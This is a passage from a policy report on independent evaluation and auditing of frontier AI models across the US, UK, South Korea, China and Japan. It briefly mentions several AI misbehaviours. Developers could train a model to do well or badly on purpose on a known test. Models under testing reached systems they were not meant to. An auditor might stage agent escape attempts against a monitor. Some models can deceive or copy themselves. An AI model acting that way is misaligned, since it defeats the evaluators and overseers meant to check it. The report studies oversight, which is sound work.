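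Developers must also reportedly keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, log access to it and limit their own employees' use. If that account is right, the framework restricts internal use during the review, which neither the EU's code nor the state laws do. But the restriction would last a month at most and would begin only when the developer was nearly ready to launch, by which time it could have been using the model internally for months.

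### The objections and the government's reasons

Smaller developers and those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download, fear that secrecy will favour their largest competitors. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

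On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking for the framework's release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology headed the list, and the other signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. The signatories accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts, but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details (ARI, 2026). They argue that secrecy weakens public accountability, disadvantages smaller developers and leaves Congress to write AI laws without knowing how the administration already reviews models.

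The claim about competition is plausible but unproven. Few small developers have a model near the frontier, and some may benefit from avoiding a review that could delay a launch by a month. The letter warns of a framework "shared only with the largest AI companies", but Forlini reports that several smaller companies attended the August meeting. The White House official also told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft. The disadvantage would be greatest for a start-up approaching the threshold for the first time, because it would have to plan a launch, and perhaps raise money for it, without having read the rules its competitors helped to shape.

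The argument about accountability is much stronger. Without seeing the framework, Congress and the public cannot tell whether officials followed their own procedures when they asked a company to delay a model or chose who would get it first. A trusted partner could gain a head start over competitors, and nobody outside the government could check that the partner had been chosen for its role in protecting infrastructure.

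The White House has said little in response. The official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. The order does not require publication, but it classifies only the benchmarking process. The official did not identify any harm that publishing the rest would cause.

There is a good security argument for keeping the test itself secret. Publishing the tasks could reveal unpatched flaws or show hostile states which attacks the NSA expects AI to make possible, and developers who knew the tasks could train a model to do well or badly on purpose. The argument for hiding the threshold is weaker. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to keep a model just below the threshold, but a developer that wants to avoid a voluntary review can decline it. None of this justifies secrecy about how the government protects developers'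 confidential information, how long a review lasts or what qualifies a company as a trusted partner.

### NIST's public guidance on testing

NIST publishes its advice on evaluation and asks the public to comment on drafts. Its best-known guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", it recommends regular assessments that involve independent assessors, internal experts who did not work on the system's front-line development, or both, so a developer can follow this recommendation without bringing in outsiders.

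NIST gives more detailed advice for language models in AI 800-2, a draft released in January 2026. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it for technical staff at developers, at companies that deploy AI and at third-party evaluators. The announcement does not set conditions for third-party evaluators' independence or access. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

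In August NIST published a draft of AI 200-2, a general framework for building evaluations suited to different uses of AI, and took comments until 6 October (NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026)). Its most recent draft on evaluation, SP 2400-801, covers "uplift", which is how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. Measuring uplift matters for weapons risks because a model that answers exam questions about viruses may still give a novice little practical help. NIST is taking comments on that draft until 22 February 2027.

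These documents give evaluators a common method that others can criticise and repeat, though none of them requires anyone to test a model. Outsiders can't criticise or repeat the NSA's benchmark. Other researchers could run most of the same benchmarks as CAISI and challenge its result if it overestimated how far DeepSeek was behind. But if the NSA's benchmark missed an important kind of attack, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and few people outside the government would be able to tell.

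The government could keep the tasks secret and still publish the method. CAISI already does something similar with PortBench, one of the tests it ran on DeepSeek's model. It keeps the tasks private but publishes the scores, and it has disclosed that the test measures whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

### Whether the government is an independent third party

CAISI is independent in the most obvious sense, that no developer controls it. Neither the EU's code nor California's law rules out government institutes as outside evaluators, so a developer could probably name CAISI in a Californian transparency report. Government evaluators can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a private firm may not lawfully hold, so for some risks they may be the only outsiders who can design a realistic test.

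But CAISI also has a duty to promote American AI. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) said one of its aims was to shape "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". CAISI's current mission includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In 2025, NIST released CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek with a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". These aims give CAISI a reason to emphasise weaknesses in Chinese models and keep quiet about those in American ones.

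This is not evidence that CAISI's measurements are wrong. CAISI reported, for example, that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that did not help American companies sell their models. The larger risk lies in what CAISI chooses to test and publish. Khanna cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the administration's AI Action Plan had asked for such evaluations.

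CAISI is also exposed to political pressure, because its leaders have to worry about losing the support of the White House, much as a private evaluator might worry about losing a client. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job of director after four days in April 2026, and the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.

These problems may not matter much to a company deciding whether to release a model. The company can act on a confidential warning from CAISI about a dangerous capability, whatever the government's wider aims. But a test with unpublished results gives the public little evidence that the developer's own claims are true.

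The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related criticism of the June order, which lets the NSA's director help set the standard and then decide which models meet it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' fees, so they could catch technical mistakes without exposing the classified tasks. However, they depend on government contracts, and the agencies they would check include existing clients.

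## The White House accord and the bills in Congress

President Trump's June order left the testing of frontier models to government agencies. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies instead on outsiders whom the companies choose. Since June, members of Congress have put forward four proposals that would make outside examination compulsory, though none has become law. The earlier proposals would have overridden state laws, probably including the Illinois audit, but the latest ones would not.

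### What the six companies agreed

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft did not, though both signed the EU's code.

The accord fills a single page, plus a page of signatures. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", a phrase quoted in Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the layers:

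1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
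4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's structure is much like the one American listed companies use for their accounts, which consists of financial controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. But the companies' outside auditors follow detailed standards and a regulator inspects their work, while the accord has no such rules behind it.

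The first layer applies during training, so it covers models that the company never releases. Starting that early makes sense because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models being tested reached systems they were not supposed to.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duty, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the text allows for future "laws or regulations". A company could unintentionally make its promises enforceable by writing them into its safety framework, because SB 53 would then oblige it to keep them.

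### The December deadlines

The accord itself set no dates. The White House announced some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the six companies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, which formally adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company promised:

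| Date | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a plan and schedule for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted its own minimum standards for those controls and, if possible, convened an independent board committee to check compliance |

Nobody set a deadline for finishing an audit, so a company that signs a contract on 31 December will have kept its promise even if the auditor starts work in the summer. The order of the dates also means that the auditor may arrive a month before the company has any minimum standards to check. The auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but would then be reviewing its own advice. If the board committee does meet in January, it will probably have no outside findings to read.

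Anthropic had already named its evaluators on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company cited the accord and announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. The other five signatories do not seem to have announced an auditor under the accord by early December.

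Whether Anthropic has thereby met the December commitment depends on which wording applies. The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", but the list of deadlines mentions only an auditor. The board could learn a great deal about a model from a risk assessment by METR and still not know whether each of the company's controls works.

### What the accord does not define

The accord does not specify who may do the third layer's work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. The gap is still real, since the EU's code, by comparison, at least lists the expertise an evaluator needs.

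Independence has no definition either. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Another signatory could adopt a looser standard and hire, for example, the firm that designed its controls. Desai proposes that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they begin and submit their work to independent review.

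The scope of an assessment could vary even more. Suppose a company has a monitor that should raise an alarm when an AI agent tries to leave its test environment. One auditor might confirm that the monitor is on and that somebody reads the alerts. Another might stage 100 escape attempts and count how many the monitor catches. Both could report that they had assessed whether the control was working, but only the second would know how often it fails.

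The second auditor would also need access to a live system, and the accord does not guarantee auditors any access. It provides for reports only to the board committee and does not require publication, so the public may never learn what an auditor found or how little it examined. METR's reports will be public because Anthropic agreed to that, but another company could insist on secrecy.

Price competition could make this worse. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Sullivan has the same commercial interest as Desai, but the mechanism he describes is familiar. If a two-week review and a six-month review both satisfy the accord, a company that only wants to satisfy it will buy the cheaper one.

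Some standards are beginning to appear. Desai points to a joint product from the AICPA and the company AIUC. It combines an ordinary SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A signatory could build on this, although testing a finished agent would not show whether the company had controlled the model properly during training.

### The case for a voluntary start

The best argument for the accord is speed. If the companies meet their deadlines, all six will have hired an auditor about three months after signing. Illinois, by contrast, gave developers almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of the audit duty. The accord also binds competitors, at least morally, to the same promises at the same time, so none has to worry that it alone is spending money and staff time on audits.

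Early audits could improve later laws by showing how much access an auditor needs, which security measures hinder the work, and how long it takes. They would also give more firms paid experience, which should ease the shortage of auditors that worried legislators in California. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the accord along roughly these lines, calling it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, sounded more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

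But legislators can learn from these audits only if someone tells them what happened, and the accord leaves that to the companies. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition made a broader objection in a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026). It argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and that audits must be mandatory as well as independent. FAR.AI, which tests developers' safeguards, signed the letter and might win business from such a rule, but most of the other signatories, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, do not sell audits.

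The voluntary approach is a good start, but it should not be a reason to postpone legislation. Companies are most likely to narrow or delay an audit when they are under pressure to launch a model, and the accord gives nobody the power to object.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the first serious attempt at a federal audit mandate with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that appeared in early June. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). Hiring an IVO is optional under California's SB 813.

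The draft authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISI, which would have issued the federal licences (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). The IVOs would have been private bodies that monitored risk continuously and reported to CAISI at least twice a year. An IVO could not have stopped a launch itself, but if it found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have gone to court (Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of the draft).

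The draft also protected IVOs from liability, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. This might have drawn firms into a risky new market, since a single missed danger could otherwise ruin them, but it would also have removed one of the main pressures on them to be careful. Industry critics complained of an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

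In July the two representatives introduced a revised bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which separated two jobs that descriptions of the draft tend to treat as one. A private auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. For the very largest developers, an IVO would also judge whether the framework was good enough.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
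|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the previous 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside examination | Annual compliance audit | The same audit, and continuing assessment by an IVO |
| Frequency of reports | Every year | At least every six months for the IVO |

The upper tier would contain roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

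The compliance audit copies much of the Illinois wording, including "substantially complied", but gives the auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents. The main weakness of the Illinois audit is that a developer can pass by promising little. The IVO's more ambitious job addresses this weakness and also covers risks from models that a developer uses only internally. The bill does not expressly require an IVO to test a model, but an applicant for a licence must set out the benchmarks and methods it would use.

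An IVO would judge a framework by whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would arguably pass, though few people would call it safe. The figures would also be very uncertain, and much of the benefit would go to the developer and its customers, while much of the risk would fall on other people.

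The rules for IVOs are much stricter than those for auditors in Illinois. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them, and would have to find that each was independent of the AI industry as a whole. That will be hard to show if only about five companies have to hire an IVO. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. This threat should discourage careless work, but it could also lead IVOs to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

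King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the July bill the "most promising legislative proposal to date" because it did not write technical standards into law. IVOs could change their methods as models changed. But two IVOs might judge similar companies differently, and a developer could hire the more lenient one. Licensing would limit this only if the Under Secretary was willing to refuse and revoke licences.

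On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the updated version still relies on IVOs, has no binding federal safety standards, and lets the government block dangerous models.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

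Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It also relies on private IVOs, but it would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model, whereas the revised FRONTIER Act would allow the release unless the government stepped in. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore delay safe models as well as dangerous ones under MONITOR.

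The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

| Proposal | Who examines the developer? | Can the government stop a release? | State laws |
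|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Private IVOs | An attorney general can go to court | Three-year override of laws on model development |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Private IVOs | Yes | No override of stronger laws |
| MONITOR Act | Private IVOs | Yes, and every covered release needs approval | No override of stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators | Yes | No override of stronger laws |

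SAFE is the only one of the four that would have outsiders test models before a company used them itself. This matters because several of the incidents that prompted the legislation happened before release. The draft depends heavily on the government's ability to hire people who can do the work, and on the judgment of a politically appointed secretary, who could block a model to punish a company or approve one as a favor.

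Hashim and colleagues note that under the bill the secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt models, but that most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, six months after Illinois's audit duty begins.

### Confidentiality in the bills

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let a developer restrict its compliance auditor much as in Illinois, but would give it less freedom to restrict an IVO. The developer's security measures would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access. The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which would give the developer less chance to soften a finding.

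A developer could redact what it published on grounds similar to those in the states. It could also redact to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", a term that could cover almost any safeguard. But it would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacted. That would fill the biggest gap in Illinois, where no state body has an explicit right to the full audit report.

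The drafting is slightly inconsistent, because another clause gives the Under Secretary access on request to a redacted version of the compliance audit. The duty to hand over full copies should probably prevail, since it is the more specific rule about redactions. State attorneys general who opted in would receive only the redacted audit. Congress could easily fix the conflict if the final text of the revised bill keeps these provisions.

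Existing law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and under the SAFE AI Act this would apply to evaluators on the government's staff. Private IVOs under the MONITOR Act would need confidentiality rules in the bill, in regulations or in their contracts.

### What would happen to state audits

The June draft would have restricted, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would have exempted laws of general applicability and rules that apply after deployment. Even so, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes that the draft could have displaced the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois audit looked especially vulnerable because it examines how a company manages risk whether or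 not the company releases a model.

The July bill would also have overridden state laws, though states could still have regulated deployment. It would have required an annual audit nationwide, very similar to the one in Illinois, so states would have lost little immediately. But they could not have gone further later, for instance by requiring developers to let outsiders test models during training. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the override and the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

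By December the politics had changed, and none of the three newer texts would override stronger state laws. Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy wanted Utah and other states to be able to write their own safeguards.

Developers might therefore face both a federal and a state examination. Illinois accepts compliance with a designated federal rule in place of its own act, but only if that rule requires comparable independent audits. Assessments by IVOs might qualify. The testing that SAFE proposes is less likely to qualify because it is not a compliance audit, so a developer could have federal staff in its offices and still need to hire an auditor for Illinois. From 2029, a federally licensed IVO that also audited compliance with SB 53 would have to register in California.

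Any bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, but SAFE is the only one of the newer proposals with a Republican sponsor, and Trump, who has resisted new safety rules, could veto any bill that passes.

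## Britain and East Asia

The British government tests frontier models before release, although no British law requires developers to submit them. South Korea has a law on severe risks, but developers can comply with it without involving a third party. China requires companies to assess a generative AI service and file it with the regulator before the public can use it. Japan relies on non-binding guidance. The English wording of the Korean, Chinese and Japanese rules comes from translations, which have no legal force.

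| | Britain | South Korea | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agreement with the developer | At least 10^26 training operations, plus other conditions | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | None that is compulsory |
| Who examines the model | UK AISI, a government body | The developer | The company or a third party it hires, then officials | The developer, with outsiders if it wishes |
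| Access | Whatever the two sides agree | The ministry can inspect records if it suspects a breach | Regulators can demand explanations and technical help | None guaranteed |
| What the examiner or company reports | Test findings | Results of the developer's risk management | A security assessment | Whatever the developer chooses |
| Who reads it | The developer, and the public in part | The ministry | The regulator | Whoever the developer chooses |
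| Result of refusing | No legal penalty | A corrective order, then a small fine | No lawful public launch | Government advice |

### How UK AISI gets access

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of a government department, not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill. They also warn that this arrangement has come under threat.

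Developers have reasons to cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which a developer can fix before attackers find them. The institute also works alongside government security experts, an advantage it shares with CAISI. Because no statute sets the terms, the institute and the developer must agree on which version of a model the institute gets, how deeply it may examine the model and for how long.

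A developer can also decline to cooperate, or cooperate late. Google DeepMind confirmed to TIME in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after releasing it. The company has since signed a memorandum of understanding on research with UK AISI, but this does not necessarily commit it to giving early access to every model.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined this weakness in November. According to its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". Such cooperation also does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Even if the institute found a serious danger the week before a launch, the company could lawfully release the model.

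### What UK AISI publishes

Developers receive the findings they need to repair their safeguards, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The public receives only a selection of the findings, and some of this secrecy protects safeguards that developers have not yet repaired. In the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described the aim as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them "before they are widely used".

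The institute is more open about general trends. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) cited the institute's finding, published in May, that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is more than a fivefold increase each year, and the newest models were well above the trend. Narayan also acknowledged that one of the summer's incidents with AI agents had involved the institute.

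In a recent evaluation of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek's model covered more than hacking.

If the institute finds a dangerous hacking skill in a closed model before release, the developer can add filters and ban abusive users. On these figures, an open-weight model with similar skills could appear within about half a year, and anyone could run it without those protections. Like CAISI, the institute can test open-weight models without the developer's permission.

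The institute's published work is much less useful for judging how a particular company behaved. It reports trends across many models, which cannot show whether a developer gave the institute a version with the safeguards removed or fixed the problems the testers found. A developer may disclose some of this in its own model report, but British law does not require it to.

### Proposals for a statutory footing

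An earlier plan for an AI bill would have turned the institute into an arm's-length government body, according to eWeek. This would have made it more independent of ministers, though it would not necessarily have gained a right to demand models, and the bill never appeared. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". In May 2026 a minister gave a similar answer to criticism of voluntary testing, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial intelligence*.

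Regulation at the point of use works well for many products. A medical regulator can judge an AI tool that reads scans because it knows what the tool is for and what harm errors could do. The approach is a poor fit for a general model that could help someone attack a power station, because an attacker will not seek a regulator's approval and the danger is best found before the model is released.

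By the autumn the government was considering measures narrower than a general AI law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported in September that the government would not support a backbench bill to ban superintelligent AI, but was exploring measures aimed at national security. In October the government announced a package of defences against AI risks, described in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the package included changes to legislation.

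Smith (2026) reports that ministers tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their own models, with sanctions for refusal. The source, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is a comment piece critical of the clause. Smith explains that a developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. On that reading, the power would depend on who uses a model, so it might not cover one that only its developer has used so far.

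The bill had still not passed on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) summarised it that day, mentioning tougher rules for essential services and a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks, but no powers over AI developers. The committee's report, published after ministers tabled the clause, still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British law. It listed independent verification of companies' claims and the power to halt a release as separate gaps, and a right to test a model would not by itself let anyone stop its launch.

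Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants other countries to agree on safeguards first. He hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. One of his four principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He told MPs that these experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne chairs the committee that called for new powers. Meanwhile, Burnham has offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can refuse.

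The disagreement became more public in December. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said on 5 December that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds argued that Britain could do little alone to restrain development in the United States and China, and might lose access to the models it needs for its own defence. He said it was "not as easy" as saying "pass a law and these risks will go away", according to Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026).

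Reynolds is right that companies can withhold products from a country of Britain's size. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain's rate was 7 per cent even though it did not require companies to submit frontier models for testing, and the EU's was only four percentage points higher despite a much broader AI law. These figures make a modest delay believable, but they are weak evidence that a narrow duty to give UK AISI access would lead companies to stop releasing models in Britain.

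A better objection is that compulsory testing could damage a relationship that now works fairly well. Engineers may speak more openly to testers who are helping them than to officials who could use the answers against their employer. Parliament could reduce this risk by keeping testing voluntary by default and giving ministers a reserve power to require it of companies that refuse, so that most developers would notice little change.

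Funding also limits the institute. Metreweli contrasted its £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion spent annually on AI worldwide. The latest Budget added £500 million, to be split between the institute, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea already regulates models that mostly come from abroad. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 32, a company whose AI system passes a compute threshold must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle. It must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results of this work to the Minister of Science and ICT.

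The Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, the same order of magnitude as in the American state laws. The decree adds conditions on how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no existing model met all of them. The condition on risk is slightly circular, because a developer may need to assess its model's risks to learn whether the law requires it to do so.

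Article 32 does not require an outside assessor. Article 30 lets the government support private bodies that verify and certify AI, but certification is voluntary. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care or hiring, should try to get certified in advance. The Act also provides for a national AI safety institute to study risks and evaluation methods, but developers do not have to submit models to it. A developer can therefore comply by testing its own model and reporting to the ministry.

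If the ministry suspects a breach, its officials can demand documents, enter business premises and examine records. The Act does not explicitly give them the right to test the model. The ministry can order a company to correct a breach of Article 32, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year on fines, which runs to January 2027 at the earliest.

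Such a fine would matter little to any company that can afford to train a frontier model. The law's rule on representatives may be more useful. Foreign companies above certain thresholds for revenue or number of Korean users must appoint someone in the country to deal with the ministry, including on the Article 32 results. This at least gives Korean officials a person to question and a legal basis for doing so.

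### China's assessment and filing

China's main binding rules on releasing models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued in 2023. Under Article 17, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this requirement broadly to public chatbots. An application built on a model that has been through the process usually needs only a simpler local registration.

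The measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. Like the EU's code, they therefore leave out internal use.

In February 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a technical document, TC260-003, that tells companies to assess a service before launch and after major changes. A company may do the assessment itself or choose and pay a third-party assessment body to do it. If the company does it, at least three responsible people must sign the report.

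TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups, which include politically forbidden content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and have people check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 per cent of the checked answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

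A 90 per cent pass mark makes some sense for offensive language, where each failure does limited harm. It would be far too low for weapons, because one correct set of instructions for making a pathogen may be enough to cause serious harm. TC260-003 advises companies to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these abilities.

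A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced this document in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, whereas China's mandatory standards are labelled just "GB". Even so, a company that needs the regulator to accept its filing has a strong reason to follow the standard.

Officials also test models themselves. Most accounts of this testing are second-hand because the authorities do not publish their questions or results. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed at first, without a clear explanation, and that the process took months. Article 19 of the measures requires companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. It also requires inspectors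 to keep trade secrets confidential.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, but the public sees little more than the names of those that passed. Users can check that a service is listed, but not how well it did or whether a third party tested it.

China's newer documents give more attention to severe risks. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It suggests grading risks by a system's use, its level of intelligence and the scale of its deployment. The framework is guidance and does not oblige a company to hire an evaluator. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, are binding, but they call for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks only in general terms and prescribe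 no test for frontier models.

### Japan's Act and voluntary guides

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, mainly encourages AI research and use. It set up a national headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with government measures on AI, but the Act sets no penalty for those that don't. It also sets no compute threshold and doesn't require testing. Article 16 lets the government study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance or advice.

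The Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2024 within its Information-technology Promotion Agency, provides the practical detail on testing in two voluntary guides, both published in English editions. The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* lists ten subjects to examine, including toxic output, misinformation, privacy, security and robustness. Another is verifiability, which means keeping enough records for somebody to check the system later. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* explains how to plan and carry out an attack on one's own system, report the findings and make improvements.

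Developers and the companies that build services on their models do most of this work themselves. They can bring in outside specialists, but the guides don't give those specialists a right of access or require anyone to publish their findings. A Japanese hospital or bank buying an AI system could make the guides binding by writing them into the contract, though few customers have enough bargaining power to get a frontier developer to agree to this.

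### Negotiation, statute and filing

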